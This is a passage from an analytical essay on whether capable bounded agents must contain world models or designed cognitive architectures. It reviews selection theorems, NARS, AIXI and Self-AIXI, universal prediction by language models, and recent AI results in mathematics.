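They assume a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and rules that never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the store room, then open the door", or a choice between such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta$ is 0.1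 and the best possible policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the agent succeeds at least 72 per cent of the time.

Let $P$ be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who knows the agent's policy can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ whose error is at most

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

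For an optimal agent and a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and at most 0.01 at depth 5,001. An agent with half the best possible success rate needs a depth of 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. An agent that often fails must therefore still contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If $P$ is 0.01, the optimal agent at depth 51 can have an error of up to 0.02, twice the probability itself.

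The estimate comes from offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a greenhouse robot has a valve that sometimes sticks. The robot presses a red or green button, then turns the valve ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the valve opens at most six times, and if it pressed green, it succeeds if the valve opens at least seven times. If the valve opens 70 per cent of the time, the probability of at least seven openings is 65 per cent, so an optimal robot presses green.

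If the dividing line moves up by one, the robot presses red, because the valve has a 62 per cent chance of opening at most seven times. An observer who sees the robot switch at this point can infer that the valve opens between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time, and more turns would narrow the range. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the observer can build a complete model of the world without looking inside the robot.

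The theorem depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for the immediate results of its next action, its policy does not narrow down any of these probabilities. In their experiment, agents learned to act in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them, but the average error of the recovered model still fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as they learned to handle deeper goals.

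*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to worlds they cannot fully observe, provided $\delta$ is below one half. This version applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states and the agent can achieve one without noticing. The goals also have no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can do no better than wander at random. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if agents were penalized for slowness, as any agent short of time is.

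### Information without organisation

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the meanings of "world model", and adds that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly. The model in Richens and colleagues' theorem is implicit in this sense, so two agents with the same policy contain the same model, even if one simulates the future and the other looks up its answers.

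The theorem implies little about how an agent is organised. Suppose a world has 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 dividing lines for each combination, there are 100,000 either-or goals. An agent could handle all of them with one table of 100,000 first choices and another of 400 directions for getting from each state to each other state. It would never predict anything, but an observer could work out the world's probabilities from the first table.

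Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only that the policy contains the model, not that the agent plans with it. They still conclude that there is no "model-free path to general agents" and that this favours designs with an explicit model. The first conclusion is right if it means the agent must have the information in some form. The second needs a further argument about computation or learning, because the agent with two tables has no explicit model and passes every test in the proof.

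Limited memory could supply part of that argument. By Cifuentes's count, a world of this size has more than $10^{600}$ goals of depth ten that offer a choice between just two sequences. No agent could store an answer to each, so an agent that can handle all of them has to compute most answers from much less stored information. A theorem about what form that information must take would be a result about architecture.

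Goertzel makes an informal claim of this kind in his mind-world correspondence principle: a mind with limited resources must share many of its environment's high-level patterns. Goertzel and Monroe give the example of hierarchy, which is prominent both in the brain and in the part of the universe where humans live. Unlike the world-model theorem, the principle is about how a mind works, not just what information its policy contains.

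But "many" and "high-level" are undefined here, and sometimes an agent does better by not following the world's dynamics. The shortcut for Sunehag's cellular automaton, for example, saves work by skipping the intermediate steps. The shortcut could be said to reflect a higher-level pattern in the automaton, but the principle rules nothing out if any successful method counts as reflecting some pattern.

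### What a memory has to distinguish

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves selection theorems that require good performance only on average and that apply when the agent cannot see everything. The cart that cannot sense whether it is loaded illustrates the theorem about memory. Suppose that, halfway along the track, the cart must bet on whether driving to the unloading point will result in a delivery. The probability of a delivery is 0.9 if the cart is loaded and 0.1 if it is empty.

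A cart that remembers its last stop wins 90 per cent of its bets. If the cart's memory is the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way in both, or toss the same coin. It then wins half its bets on average if the two cases are equally common. Nayebi measures regret as the shortfall relative to the best possible result, here $1-0.5/0.9\approx0.44$. Any cart with a lower average regret must therefore have a memory that distinguishes loaded from empty. In general,

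$$\text{average regret}\;\ge\;q\cdot\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

where $q$ is the probability that the memory confuses two situations that call for opposite bets, and $\gamma$ is how far the probabilities in both situations are from one half. For the cart without a memory, $q$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.4, which again gives 0.44.

The theorem holds whatever the memory is made of, whether a single bit, a pattern of activity in a neural network or a link in a hypergraph. Nayebi also derives what the paper calls informational modularity, meaning that if the tests fall into separate blocks, the agent's memory must keep the distinctions each block requires. A single undivided memory that keeps all the distinctions satisfies this result as well as separate modules do, so the result does not support the idea that facts and skills need separate stores.

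Nayebi also shows that if two agents have almost no regret on the same tests and store no unnecessary distinctions, their memories are the same up to relabelling. This holds only for the distinctions that the tests require, so agents with different tasks can have different memories.

Relabelling can also greatly change how much computation a task takes. An agent that remembers two large primes and one that remembers only their product have the same information, since each memory determines the other. But only the first can decrypt an RSA message in a reasonable time.

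### Agreement among designs

If designers of different architectures keep arriving at the same parts, those parts may not be arbitrary. In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom described what Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, the architectures they had long worked on, had in common. They called this a standard model of the mind, and it later became known as the Common Model of Cognition. The model has a working memory for the present situation, separate long-term memories for facts and skills, and modules for perception and movement. It runs in cycles, which correspond to roughly 50 milliseconds in humans. Each cycle selects a single action, such as a movement or a change to working memory, and complex thought takes many cycles. Later proposals add emotion and the monitoring of one's own thinking.

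According to De los Riscos and colleagues, Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom contrasted the Common Model with an earlier "generic architecture" by Goertzel and two co-authors. The generic architecture combined ideas from several architectures and aimed to be complete, while the Common Model includes only what researchers agree on. The Common Model is a safer assumption for a theorist who has to assume some architecture, because it has fewer disputed parts.

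However, it is a model of humanlike minds, and the three architectures behind it drew heavily on human psychology. Because they share that source, their agreement is evidence about people, and perhaps about machines that resemble them, but only weak evidence about bounded agents in general.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, calls this difficulty a "sample of one", since humans are the only general intelligence available to study. Bakshi therefore accepts a structural requirement only if every general intelligence would need it, it does not follow from the other requirements, it operates at its own level of description, and at least two independent research traditions support it. These criteria reduce 30 candidates to 23. But three of the four fields Bakshi draws on (anthropology, law and economics) mostly study people, so two of them could agree on a trait that only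 humans need.

Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, also want a theory to explain why every intelligent system should have a given trait. They think that cognitive science mostly describes what humans do, and that some human traits may be accidents of history.

### Deriving a design from scarcity

*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) summarises a 2019 paper in which Pei Wang describes intelligence as lifelong adaptation to a changing world, in real time and with insufficient information. Wang treats the shortage of knowledge and resources as permanent and derives a design from it. A system with finite storage has to rank its memories and forget some of them. If tasks can arrive at any moment, it has to divide its time among them and give the best answer it has when time runs out. If new evidence can always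 arrive, it has to keep every belief open to revision and record how much evidence supports it.

Wang's reasoning system NARS puts this into practice. For each belief, it stores the proportion of evidence in favour and a confidence, which in the usual version is

$$\frac{w}{w+1}$$

where $w$ is the amount of evidence. A rule that has held in three cases out of four has a proportion of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. If it has held in 75 cases out of 100, the proportion is the same but the confidence is 0.99. The confidence never reaches 1, so further evidence can always change the belief. NARS also gives its tasks and beliefs priorities, and spends more of its time on those with higher ones.

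The derivation of NARS is the most direct answer to the objection about arbitrary choice, because it starts from what all bounded agents share. But that premise implies only a list of requirements, which many designs can meet. For example, Russell and Subramanian's sequence of programs for unknown deadlines always has its best answer so far ready, without needing explicit beliefs. NARS's confidence formula is likewise one of many that rise with the evidence and never reach 1. Getting from the requirements to NARS takes further choices, which another designer could make differently.

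Wang and colleagues argue that the usual theory of computational complexity does not suit minds, because a mind links many small steps together as circumstances require. It may therefore treat the same problem differently each time, and its problem-solving has no fixed running time. This is a good objection to theorems that treat every problem as new, such as the one about the mail sorter. But a program with a stored state can also respond differently to the same question on different days. Russell and Subramanian's general definition already allows for this, because it scores a program on everything it does over time.

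### One language for many architectures

De los Riscos and colleagues use category theory to describe each architecture in three layers, without choosing among architectures. The syntax layer specifies the components and how the output of one can feed into another. The knowledge layer specifies what kinds of knowledge can exist and which operations can change them. The constraint layer connects the other two and sets laws for implementing them. An agent is an implementation of the first two layers that obeys those laws. In reinforcement learning, one such law is the Bellman equation, which requires the value of a state to equal the expected sum of the immediate reward and the (usually discounted) value of the next state.

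Their clinic example separates the first two layers by comparing the doctor with the fixed routine to a colleague who follows the same routine. That doctor can split one disease into two when the evidence requires it, but the colleague can only adjust the probabilities in a single fixed theory.

Suppose half the patients with a diagnosis have disease A and half have disease B. One treatment cures 90 per cent of A cases and 30 per cent of B cases, and another cures 30 per cent of A and 90 per cent of B. The second doctor finds that each treatment cures 60 per cent of patients, and never exceeds that rate, however many patients arrive. The first doctor splits the diagnosis, learns to tell the diseases apart and cures 90 per cent.

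Two robots that must find their way to a café differ only in syntax. Both correct their estimates of travel time by the same rule, but one treats traffic, weather and time of day as a single block and updates everything at once, while the other makes separate predictions and corrects only the one that was wrong.

AIXI is one of the paper's case studies, alongside reinforcement learning, causal reinforcement learning and schema-based learning. The law that characterises AIXI's family requires the policy to come from alternating maxima and averages, as in the AIXI rule. On this description, AIXI is a highly centralised architecture with one history, one mixture of programs and one planning rule. It has no separate memories or processes like Soar's, so whether it has an architecture depends on the definition. If the definition is broad enough to include AIXI, the claim that bounded agents need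 an architecture excludes very little, and a useful version of the claim has to specify which architecture they need.

The main result about agents is that if architecture A translates into architecture B, and the translation respects A's laws, an agent built on B can also serve as an agent for A. For example, the second doctor's architecture translates into the first's because the first doctor can do everything the second can. The first doctor can serve as an agent for the second architecture simply by never splitting a disease.

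De los Riscos and colleagues only sketch the proof. They mark their section on the properties of architectures as "deprecated" and plan to rewrite it. They say the framework should make it possible to prove theorems about which architectures reduce to others or are more expressive. The three layers don't include measures of time or memory. Someone could specify how much computation each component uses, and then use the framework to compare how much two architectures need for the same task.

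### Memory plus policy

*A Minimal Architecture for General Cognition* (Gashler, Kindle and Smith, 2015) describes an agent with only two learned functions, one that updates its memory from each observation and one that chooses an action from the memory. If the memory is large enough and the functions are flexible enough, this agent can act as well as one with any other architecture. So a theorem about what agents can achieve with unlimited resources cannot show that they need a planner, separate memory stores or cooperating processes.

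Gashler and colleagues reject this design because it is very hard to train. They argue that it needs a teacher who can specify the right action in every situation, and that it could never surpass its teacher. Their own design, MANIC, adds three models and a planner. One model predicts what will happen next, another links the agent's beliefs to what it sees, and the third rates situations. The predictive part can learn from everything the agent observes, even without a teacher.

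They tested this part on images of a simulated crane. Each image consisted of 9,216 numbers, but the crane could move in only two ways, so they compressed each image to two numbers. The trained model accurately predicted the crane's movements several hundred steps ahead.

The crane is a good example of how separating prediction from choice can make learning easier. But the argument about teachers is too strong, since a policy with a memory can also learn from rewards, and then no teacher limits it. Difficulty of training is mainly a problem for whoever builds the agent. It becomes part of the theory if the agent has to learn during its lifetime, because learning then uses the agent's computing time.

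*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (Özkural, 2011) is similarly minimal, deriving axioms for AI from Solomonoff's work. These axioms require a universal computer, the ability to learn any program, probabilistic prediction and a preference for simple hypotheses. Özkural adds that the system must use past experience to solve later problems faster, but treats a cognitive architecture as "entirely optional". In an experiment, Özkural's system solved six simple problems in 245 seconds when it could reuse parts of earlier solutions, compared with 7,150 seconds without reuse.

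### A test for structural assumptions

A theorist who proposes a structural assumption should be able to say whether any result based on it would still hold without the assumption, and whether the result would still hold on a different machine or with a different implementation.

Özkural's experiment supports assuming a memory of earlier solutions, since the system took 29 times as long without one. It doesn't show whether such a memory can be derived. The system wrote its programs in Scheme, and Özkural acknowledges that a high-level language like this already contains much intelligence. The saving might be larger or smaller in another language.

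A result often needs weaker assumptions than its author made. The first doctor's 90 per cent cure rate depends on distinguishing A from B, which that doctor does by splitting a disease in two. A doctor with a single theory would do equally well if the theory included the symptom that distinguishes them. Similarly, processes with a shared memory need fewer translators as long as they use a common format, which an ordinary database could provide just as well as a hypergraph.

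The advantage of the alphabetical index of 1,024 names depends on the machine being able to jump to any entry in one step. A machine that has to move along a tape passes 512 entries to reach the middle of the list, then 256 more, then 128, and so on, for a total of up to about 1,000. A simple scan passes about 512 on average, so the index is slower if movement takes most of the time.

The theorems of Richens and colleagues and of Nayebi still apply if an agent's implementation changes but its policy doesn't, so they cannot distinguish a fast agent from a slow one. A theorem about computing time must depend more on the machine. It can specify the machine, as Russell and Subramanian do, or allow for a modest difference in speed, as they do with their factor of four.

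The assumption that a mind has separate memories for facts and skills appears in both the Common Model and Goertzel's work. It cannot be tested this way until someone states how much a bounded agent gains from the separation.

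## What large learned models show about the need for architecture

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It stores everything it learns, whether facts about chemistry or the skill of long division, in the same set of numerical weights, with no separate memories designed for facts and skills. The success of these models is the main practical reason to doubt that a capable agent needs a designed cognitive architecture.

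### The Bitter Lesson

Doubt about the need for architecture predates today's large models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform all others by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. With a fixed amount of computation, researchers can hardly improve a system except by building in human knowledge. But over a slightly longer period than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and simpler methods that can use it perform better. In chess, for instance, programs that searched deeply beat programs that encoded human understanding of the game.

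Sutton also argues in his essay that the contents of minds, such as our ways of thinking about space or objects, are too complex to write down, so designers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover those contents.

This advice counts more against hand-written knowledge than against architecture. Soar's two memories and its cycle contain nothing about space or objects, and Sutton's meta-methods, search and learning, are also fixed parts of a system. An architecture conflicts with the advice only where its fixed parts build in a guess about what the mind will contain, as Goertzel's separate systems for skills, facts and episodes arguably do.

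More computation doesn't make every general method work. Genewein and colleagues use Sutton's essay to argue for scaling, but they note that giving brute-force search more computation fails in nearly every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. Progress there came from searching more efficiently, with better priors, rules of thumb and learned estimates of how good a position is. AIXI*tl* is an extreme case, because each doubling of computation lets it consider programs only one bit longer.

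### Learning to predict like Solomonoff

Genewein and colleagues also make the case for general methods in theoretical terms, starting with how language models learn. During training, a model assigns a probability $p$ to the symbol that comes next and is penalized by $-\log_2 p$ bits, called the log-loss. The log-loss is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, 3 bits when $p$ is one eighth, and close to zero when $p$ is close to 1.

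Suppose half the training sequences come from a machine that prints only 1s, and half from a fair coin whose sides are 0 and 1. The model sees 1, 1, 1 and has to predict what follows. Every sequence from the machine starts this way, but only one in eight from the coin does, so the machine produced 8/9 of the sequences that start with three 1s. The next symbol is therefore a 1 with probability

$$\frac{8}{9}\times1+\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{17}{18}$$

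and 17/18 is also the prediction with the lowest average loss. Someone who knew about both sources and applied Bayes' rule would give the same answer. The model gets there just by reducing its loss, without anyone programming the rule into it.

We can replace the two sources with all programs, picking each program by feeding random bits to a universal computer. A program of $\ell$ bits is picked with probability $2^{-\ell}$, which is its weight in the universal prior, so the prediction with the lowest loss is now Solomonoff's. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) proves that training a network on the programs' outputs leads to Solomonoff's predictor in the limit, assuming unlimited data, a network that can represent the answer, and a training method that can find it. Researchers call this approach amortised prediction, because the work of weighing programs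 is done during training and the finished network reuses it. The network's weights then stay fixed, and it adapts to a new sequence only through its memory of that sequence.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this with five types of network, each in three sizes. Two were a plain recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a summary forward, and the LSTM, a recurrent network that retains information longer. Two others added an explicit stack or tape to a recurrent network. The fifth was the transformer, used in today's language models, which can draw on every symbol in its window. All were trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, each 256 symbols long.

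Larger networks did better throughout. On sequences from randomly generated context trees, the largest transformer matched the known optimal predictor and the largest LSTM came close. The transformer also did best on a mixture of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers trained only on the output of random programs showed a slight rise in accuracy on those tasks, so some of what they had learned carried over.

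The form of the memory mattered too. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. The networks with a tape were among the worst on the context-tree data, although a tape is the kind of memory a universal computer needs. Grau-Moya and colleagues suspect that these networks never learned to use the tape. The experiment supports learning from general data, but also shows that networks with the same training can perform differently because of their fixed parts.

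Genewein and colleagues extend the argument from random programs to Internet text. They treat this text as a sample from a vast range of sources, so a model that learns to predict it approximates universal prediction with limited resources. People wrote most of the text, which makes it far more relevant to human tasks than the output of random programs. Choosing it as training data also means choosing which environments count, much like choosing $\nu$ in Goertzel's measures.

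### Small average errors, large rare ones

No real network reaches the lowest possible loss. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) asked how much a small shortfall matters. Let $\eta$ be the network's total extra loss in bits, compared with the ideal mixture of environments, and let $w$ be the weight of one environment in that mixture. They proved that the network's total squared prediction error in that environment is at most about

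$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

With an extra loss of 0.01 bits, the limit is about 22 for an environment of weight $2^{-10}$ and about 12 million for one of weight $2^{-30}$.

The limit is so high because errors in rare situations hardly affect the average. If a sequence's opening has a probability of one in a billion under the mixture, replacing the predictor's next ten million predictions with blind guesses adds at most a billionth of a bit per guess to the average loss, or at most 0.01 bits in total. But an agent that actually encounters that opening has a useless predictor for the next ten million symbols. Under the universal prior, the possible error grows as $2^K$, where $K$ is the length of the environment's shortest program. The number of mistakes a learned predictor makes may therefore include an exponential factor similar to the one in AIXI*tl*'s computing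 time.

The extra error, averaged over environments by their weights, is only of order $\eta$. This could explain why models do well on broad tests and still fail in unusual cases. Li and Teng also show that training on more examples from a neglected family of tasks reduces the risk on that family, but someone has to know which family matters.

Tom Sterkenburg raised a stronger objection. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), he concluded in 2018 that no computable approximation can keep any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor. For any computable predictor, a program can run that predictor and always print the symbol to which it assigns a lower probability. The predictor's total error then grows without limit, while Solomonoff's stays finite. So by Li and Teng's own theorem, no computable predictor can stay within a fixed loss of the full universal mixture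 on infinite sequences. For a real network, the bound can apply only to sequences of limited length or to a narrower mixture.

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, compared language models with a small universal-style predictor that they could calculate exactly. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a machine with five kinds of instruction, and calculated what a Bayesian with a prior over those programs would predict from a few examples. They then gave similar examples to 105 language model configurations.

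The best model answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly. But of the 46 configurations whose probabilities the experimenters could measure, 45 were further from the exact predictions than a predictor that treats each symbol as a random keystroke. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the exact predictions. They also lost about one solution they had found for every two they gained, compared with one for every nine for the exact predictor.

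The models were not told which machine had produced the examples or what prior the reference used. There is little reason to expect a model trained on human text to share the prior of a five-instruction machine, so its distance from the reference doesn't show that it reasons badly. The problem is again the choice of reference machine. Until someone specifies the prior, the claim that language models approximate universal prediction rules out very little.

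### Self-AIXI

A predictor still needs a way to choose actions before it can be an agent. AIXI chooses them by exhaustive planning. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes an alternative, Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions as well as the environment. For each action it could take now, it estimates the reward that would follow if it then behaved as it predicts it will, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Each choice becomes new evidence about its own behaviour, so its estimates gradually take its improvements into account.

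Planning from scratch discards most of its results whenever a new observation arrives, whereas learning stores them to reduce later work. Catt and colleagues compared simple approximations of a planning agent and a self-predicting agent, both using context trees as predictors. The self-predicting agent did better in three environments and equally well in two.

Self-prediction can also keep an agent from improving. Suppose a door on the right leads to a reward of 0.5, and a door on the left leads to a room with two levers. One lever gives a reward of 1, the other gives nothing, and the agent knows which is which. AIXI values the left door at 1. If Self-AIXI expects to pull the good lever only 30 per cent of the time, it values the left door at 0.3 and goes right. It would certainly pull the good lever once inside the room, but it never goes in, so it never learns this.

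Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's, but only under a condition that excludes traps of this kind. They conjectured that the condition usually holds. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee dropped the condition and instead had the agent occasionally act at random. The agent then sometimes enters the room by chance, pulls the good lever and revises its expectations.

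Kim and Lee proved that such an agent eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best possible performance. They proved the same for their own agent, which doesn't model the environment. With a margin of 0.1 and future rewards discounted by 1 per cent a round, their agent can make at most one random choice in 10,000 rounds. The theorem doesn't limit how many rounds the agent needs. It also assumes a perfect Bayesian learner whose hypotheses include the consequences of its own policy, and the known way to guarantee this uses a reflective oracle.

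Even Self-AIXI has some structure. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, it keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the environment, and it also needs a rule that combines the two to choose an action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that this arrangement arguably describes human planning too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

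Genewein and colleagues combine these results to argue that if training can produce a nearly universal predictor, and prediction can do most of the planning, the current method might go a long way towards general intelligence. They call the argument "neither complete nor conclusive". It holds only if networks can represent such a predictor and training methods can find it. They leave open whether the programs that people wrap around language models do the planning an agent needs, and how far models learn to plan implicitly when training rewards good results.

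They also report fairly broad agreement that the current method will not reach human-level general intelligence without additions such as better working memory and the ability to keep learning during use. A cognitive architecture specifies parts of this kind, although researchers may find ways to make a network learn them.

### Mathematics in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the model solved or made progress on 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them.

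A model given a single prompt has to find its own approach, so nobody has to design a procedure for each problem. But the number of prompts is a poor measure of how much organisation the work requires, because one prompt can start a long chain of reasoning in which the model tries an idea, checks it and starts again.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, was organised very differently. In September 2026 the company's agents proved that the three-dimensional equations, with a smooth external force, can break down in finite time. According to Sunehag's account of OpenAI's report, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A single agent writing at the same speed would have needed about a century to produce as much.

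The proof came from a system of many interacting processes, which a defender of architecture can cite as support. But there was no control condition, such as one agent with the same total computation, so nobody knows how much the messages between processes contributed. Sunehag notes that a group can outperform its members and still need more total work than a single system with their combined resources.

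Cognitive synergy also requires processes with different strengths. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's groups of AI agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising. Ten thousand similar agents can finish a task sooner than one, even if none of them can help when another gets stuck.

Both results weaken the idea that a highly capable agent needs hand-designed memories and reasoning processes. They don't refute it for general intelligence, because mathematics is an unusually favourable field, where a computer can often check the answer.

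### The same model with and without notes

An experiment that keeps the model fixed is better evidence about architecture than a comparison between complete systems. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave existing language models a file of notes that they kept between problems. After each problem, the model updated the file with strategies and pieces of code that seemed worth keeping. The model's weights never changed, and nobody told it which answers were right.

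One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 10 per cent of the puzzles without the notes and 99 per cent with them. It had found that a short program could try the possible combinations, and the notes let it reuse that program on later puzzles. With the notes, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled its score on problems from a mathematics competition.

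Both conditions used the same weights, so a theory that described only the trained network would not explain most of the difference between them. However, the puzzles were ideal for this memory because one short program solves them all. The two systems also did not use equal computation, since updating the notes required extra. A plain text file was enough, which is evidence for lasting memory but not for a hypergraph or for separate stores of facts and skills.

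### Is a language model an architecture?

A defender of Goertzel's claim can reply that language models already have an architecture. *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (Rosenbloom, 2025) treats a model's fixed structure as its architecture and its learned weights as variable content, like knowledge and skills. In a transformer, the context window and layers are fixed, and training sets the weights. Rosenbloom finds that a transformer in its pure form lacks at least two abilities that many cognitive architectures have: learning during use and reflecting on their own thinking. A file of notes and a program that prompts the model to check its work partly supply these abilities.

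The reply is correct, but a definition that broad also covers AIXI. To be useful, the claim has to be about what follows from particular parts.

Some results of this kind exist for transformers. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite work by Bingbin Liu and colleagues on finite automata, which are simple machines that update a limited memory after each symbol. One example tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s. Running such a machine on 1,024 symbols normally takes 1,024 sequential steps. A transformer can get the same result in roughly ten layers, up to a constant factor, because the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. This follows from how a transformer combines information from many positions at once, so a theorist who assumed only "a program with a stored state" could not derive it. Training may not find this shortcut, as the failures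 on longer sequences suggest.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), by Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to describe complete language agents in terms of cognitive architecture. Its framework, CoALA, gives an agent a working memory for the current situation and long-term memories for past events, facts and skills. The memory for skills includes the model's weights and the code around it. An agent can act on the world, or act internally by reasoning, retrieving information from memory or storing it there. In each cycle it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

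This is close to Soar and the Common Model of Cognition, and the internal actions resemble those in Goertzel's formal agents. In CoALA's terms, GPT-4o's stored puzzle solver is a skill in long-term memory, and saving it was an internal action. The description makes it easier to compare agents and notice what one lacks. But it doesn't predict that the notes would raise the score from 10 per cent to 99, or how much computation they would use. CoALA shows that researchers can describe language agents as cognitive architectures, but it doesn't show that a theory of such agents has to describe them that way.

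### Goertzel on language models

Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, attributed many practical weaknesses of language models, including false statements and poor multi-step reasoning, to gaps in their architecture. He argued that incrementally improving these models was not a viable route to human-level general intelligence with a realistic amount of computation, but thought they could be important components of a larger system.

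Goertzel drew the boundary of language-model systems broadly, including those that combine a model with other software, as long as the model does most of the coordinating. So if a language model decides when to use its notes and tools, the success of those notes and tools doesn't vindicate the alternative Goertzel had in mind. Goertzel's newer agent, OmegaClaw, whose language model directs its logic engines, seems to fall close to this boundary.

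Goertzel also called the models of 2023 "closed-scope", meaning that they were impressive across the huge range of tasks found on the Internet but tied to what people knew when the training data were collected. The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with this description, because nobody had the proofs before. A scope that includes original research in mathematics is no longer closed in the sense that made "closed-scope" a criticism, even if proving a new theorem is still a familiar type of task because the Internet is full of proofs.

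Goertzel's diagnosis has proved more accurate than the forecast. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still list gaps, such as continual learning and robust planning, that overlap with those cognitive architectures were meant to fill. It is still unclear whether filling them requires a designed component or just a different kind of training.

### Predicting success and explaining it

People can build a working system without having a theory of it, and Genewein and colleagues accept that superintelligence may arrive before anyone has connected the mathematical theory to the practice of deep learning.

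Predicting how a model's performance will improve with scale, though, does not require an account of its thoughts. Genewein and colleagues note that performance often improves with parameters, data and computation according to approximate power laws. Suppose the part of the loss that training can still remove shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation. Ten times as much computation then reduces that part by about 11 per cent. A company can use such a relationship to estimate the benefit of a larger model before paying for it.

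If this counts as saying something useful about a bounded system, it is further evidence against the strongest version of the 2017 claim, that nothing useful can be said without modelling the agent's internal structure. Li and Teng's bound is similar evidence, since it applies to any predictor with a given loss, however it is built. But a power law describes only the family of networks and the training method that researchers fitted it to, so it can't be used to calculate what a new kind of memory would do.

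All of this evidence is consistent with the more modest claim that assuming an architecture makes a theory more informative, and the result about automata and the experiment with notes both support it. The successes of language models leave unclear which level of structure to describe. Rosenbloom observes that a few general equations can specify a generative architecture, while the trained system is a mass of parameter values with few evident principles. Most of what a particular model can do depends on those values.

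A correct answer from such a system does not explain how the system works, and may not even explain the answer. Shortly before the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao argued, in Sunehag's account, that solving famous problems is mainly a proxy for gaining insight, and that a solution from a closed system with enormous computing power would add almost nothing to mathematics. However, one paper built on the new theorem the next day with a language model's help, and another explained part of the construction more clearly. A theory of the agents that found the proof would require similar explanatory work on the agents themselves. If Sutton is right about the contents of minds, much of what researchers find may be too complicated to state as a principle.
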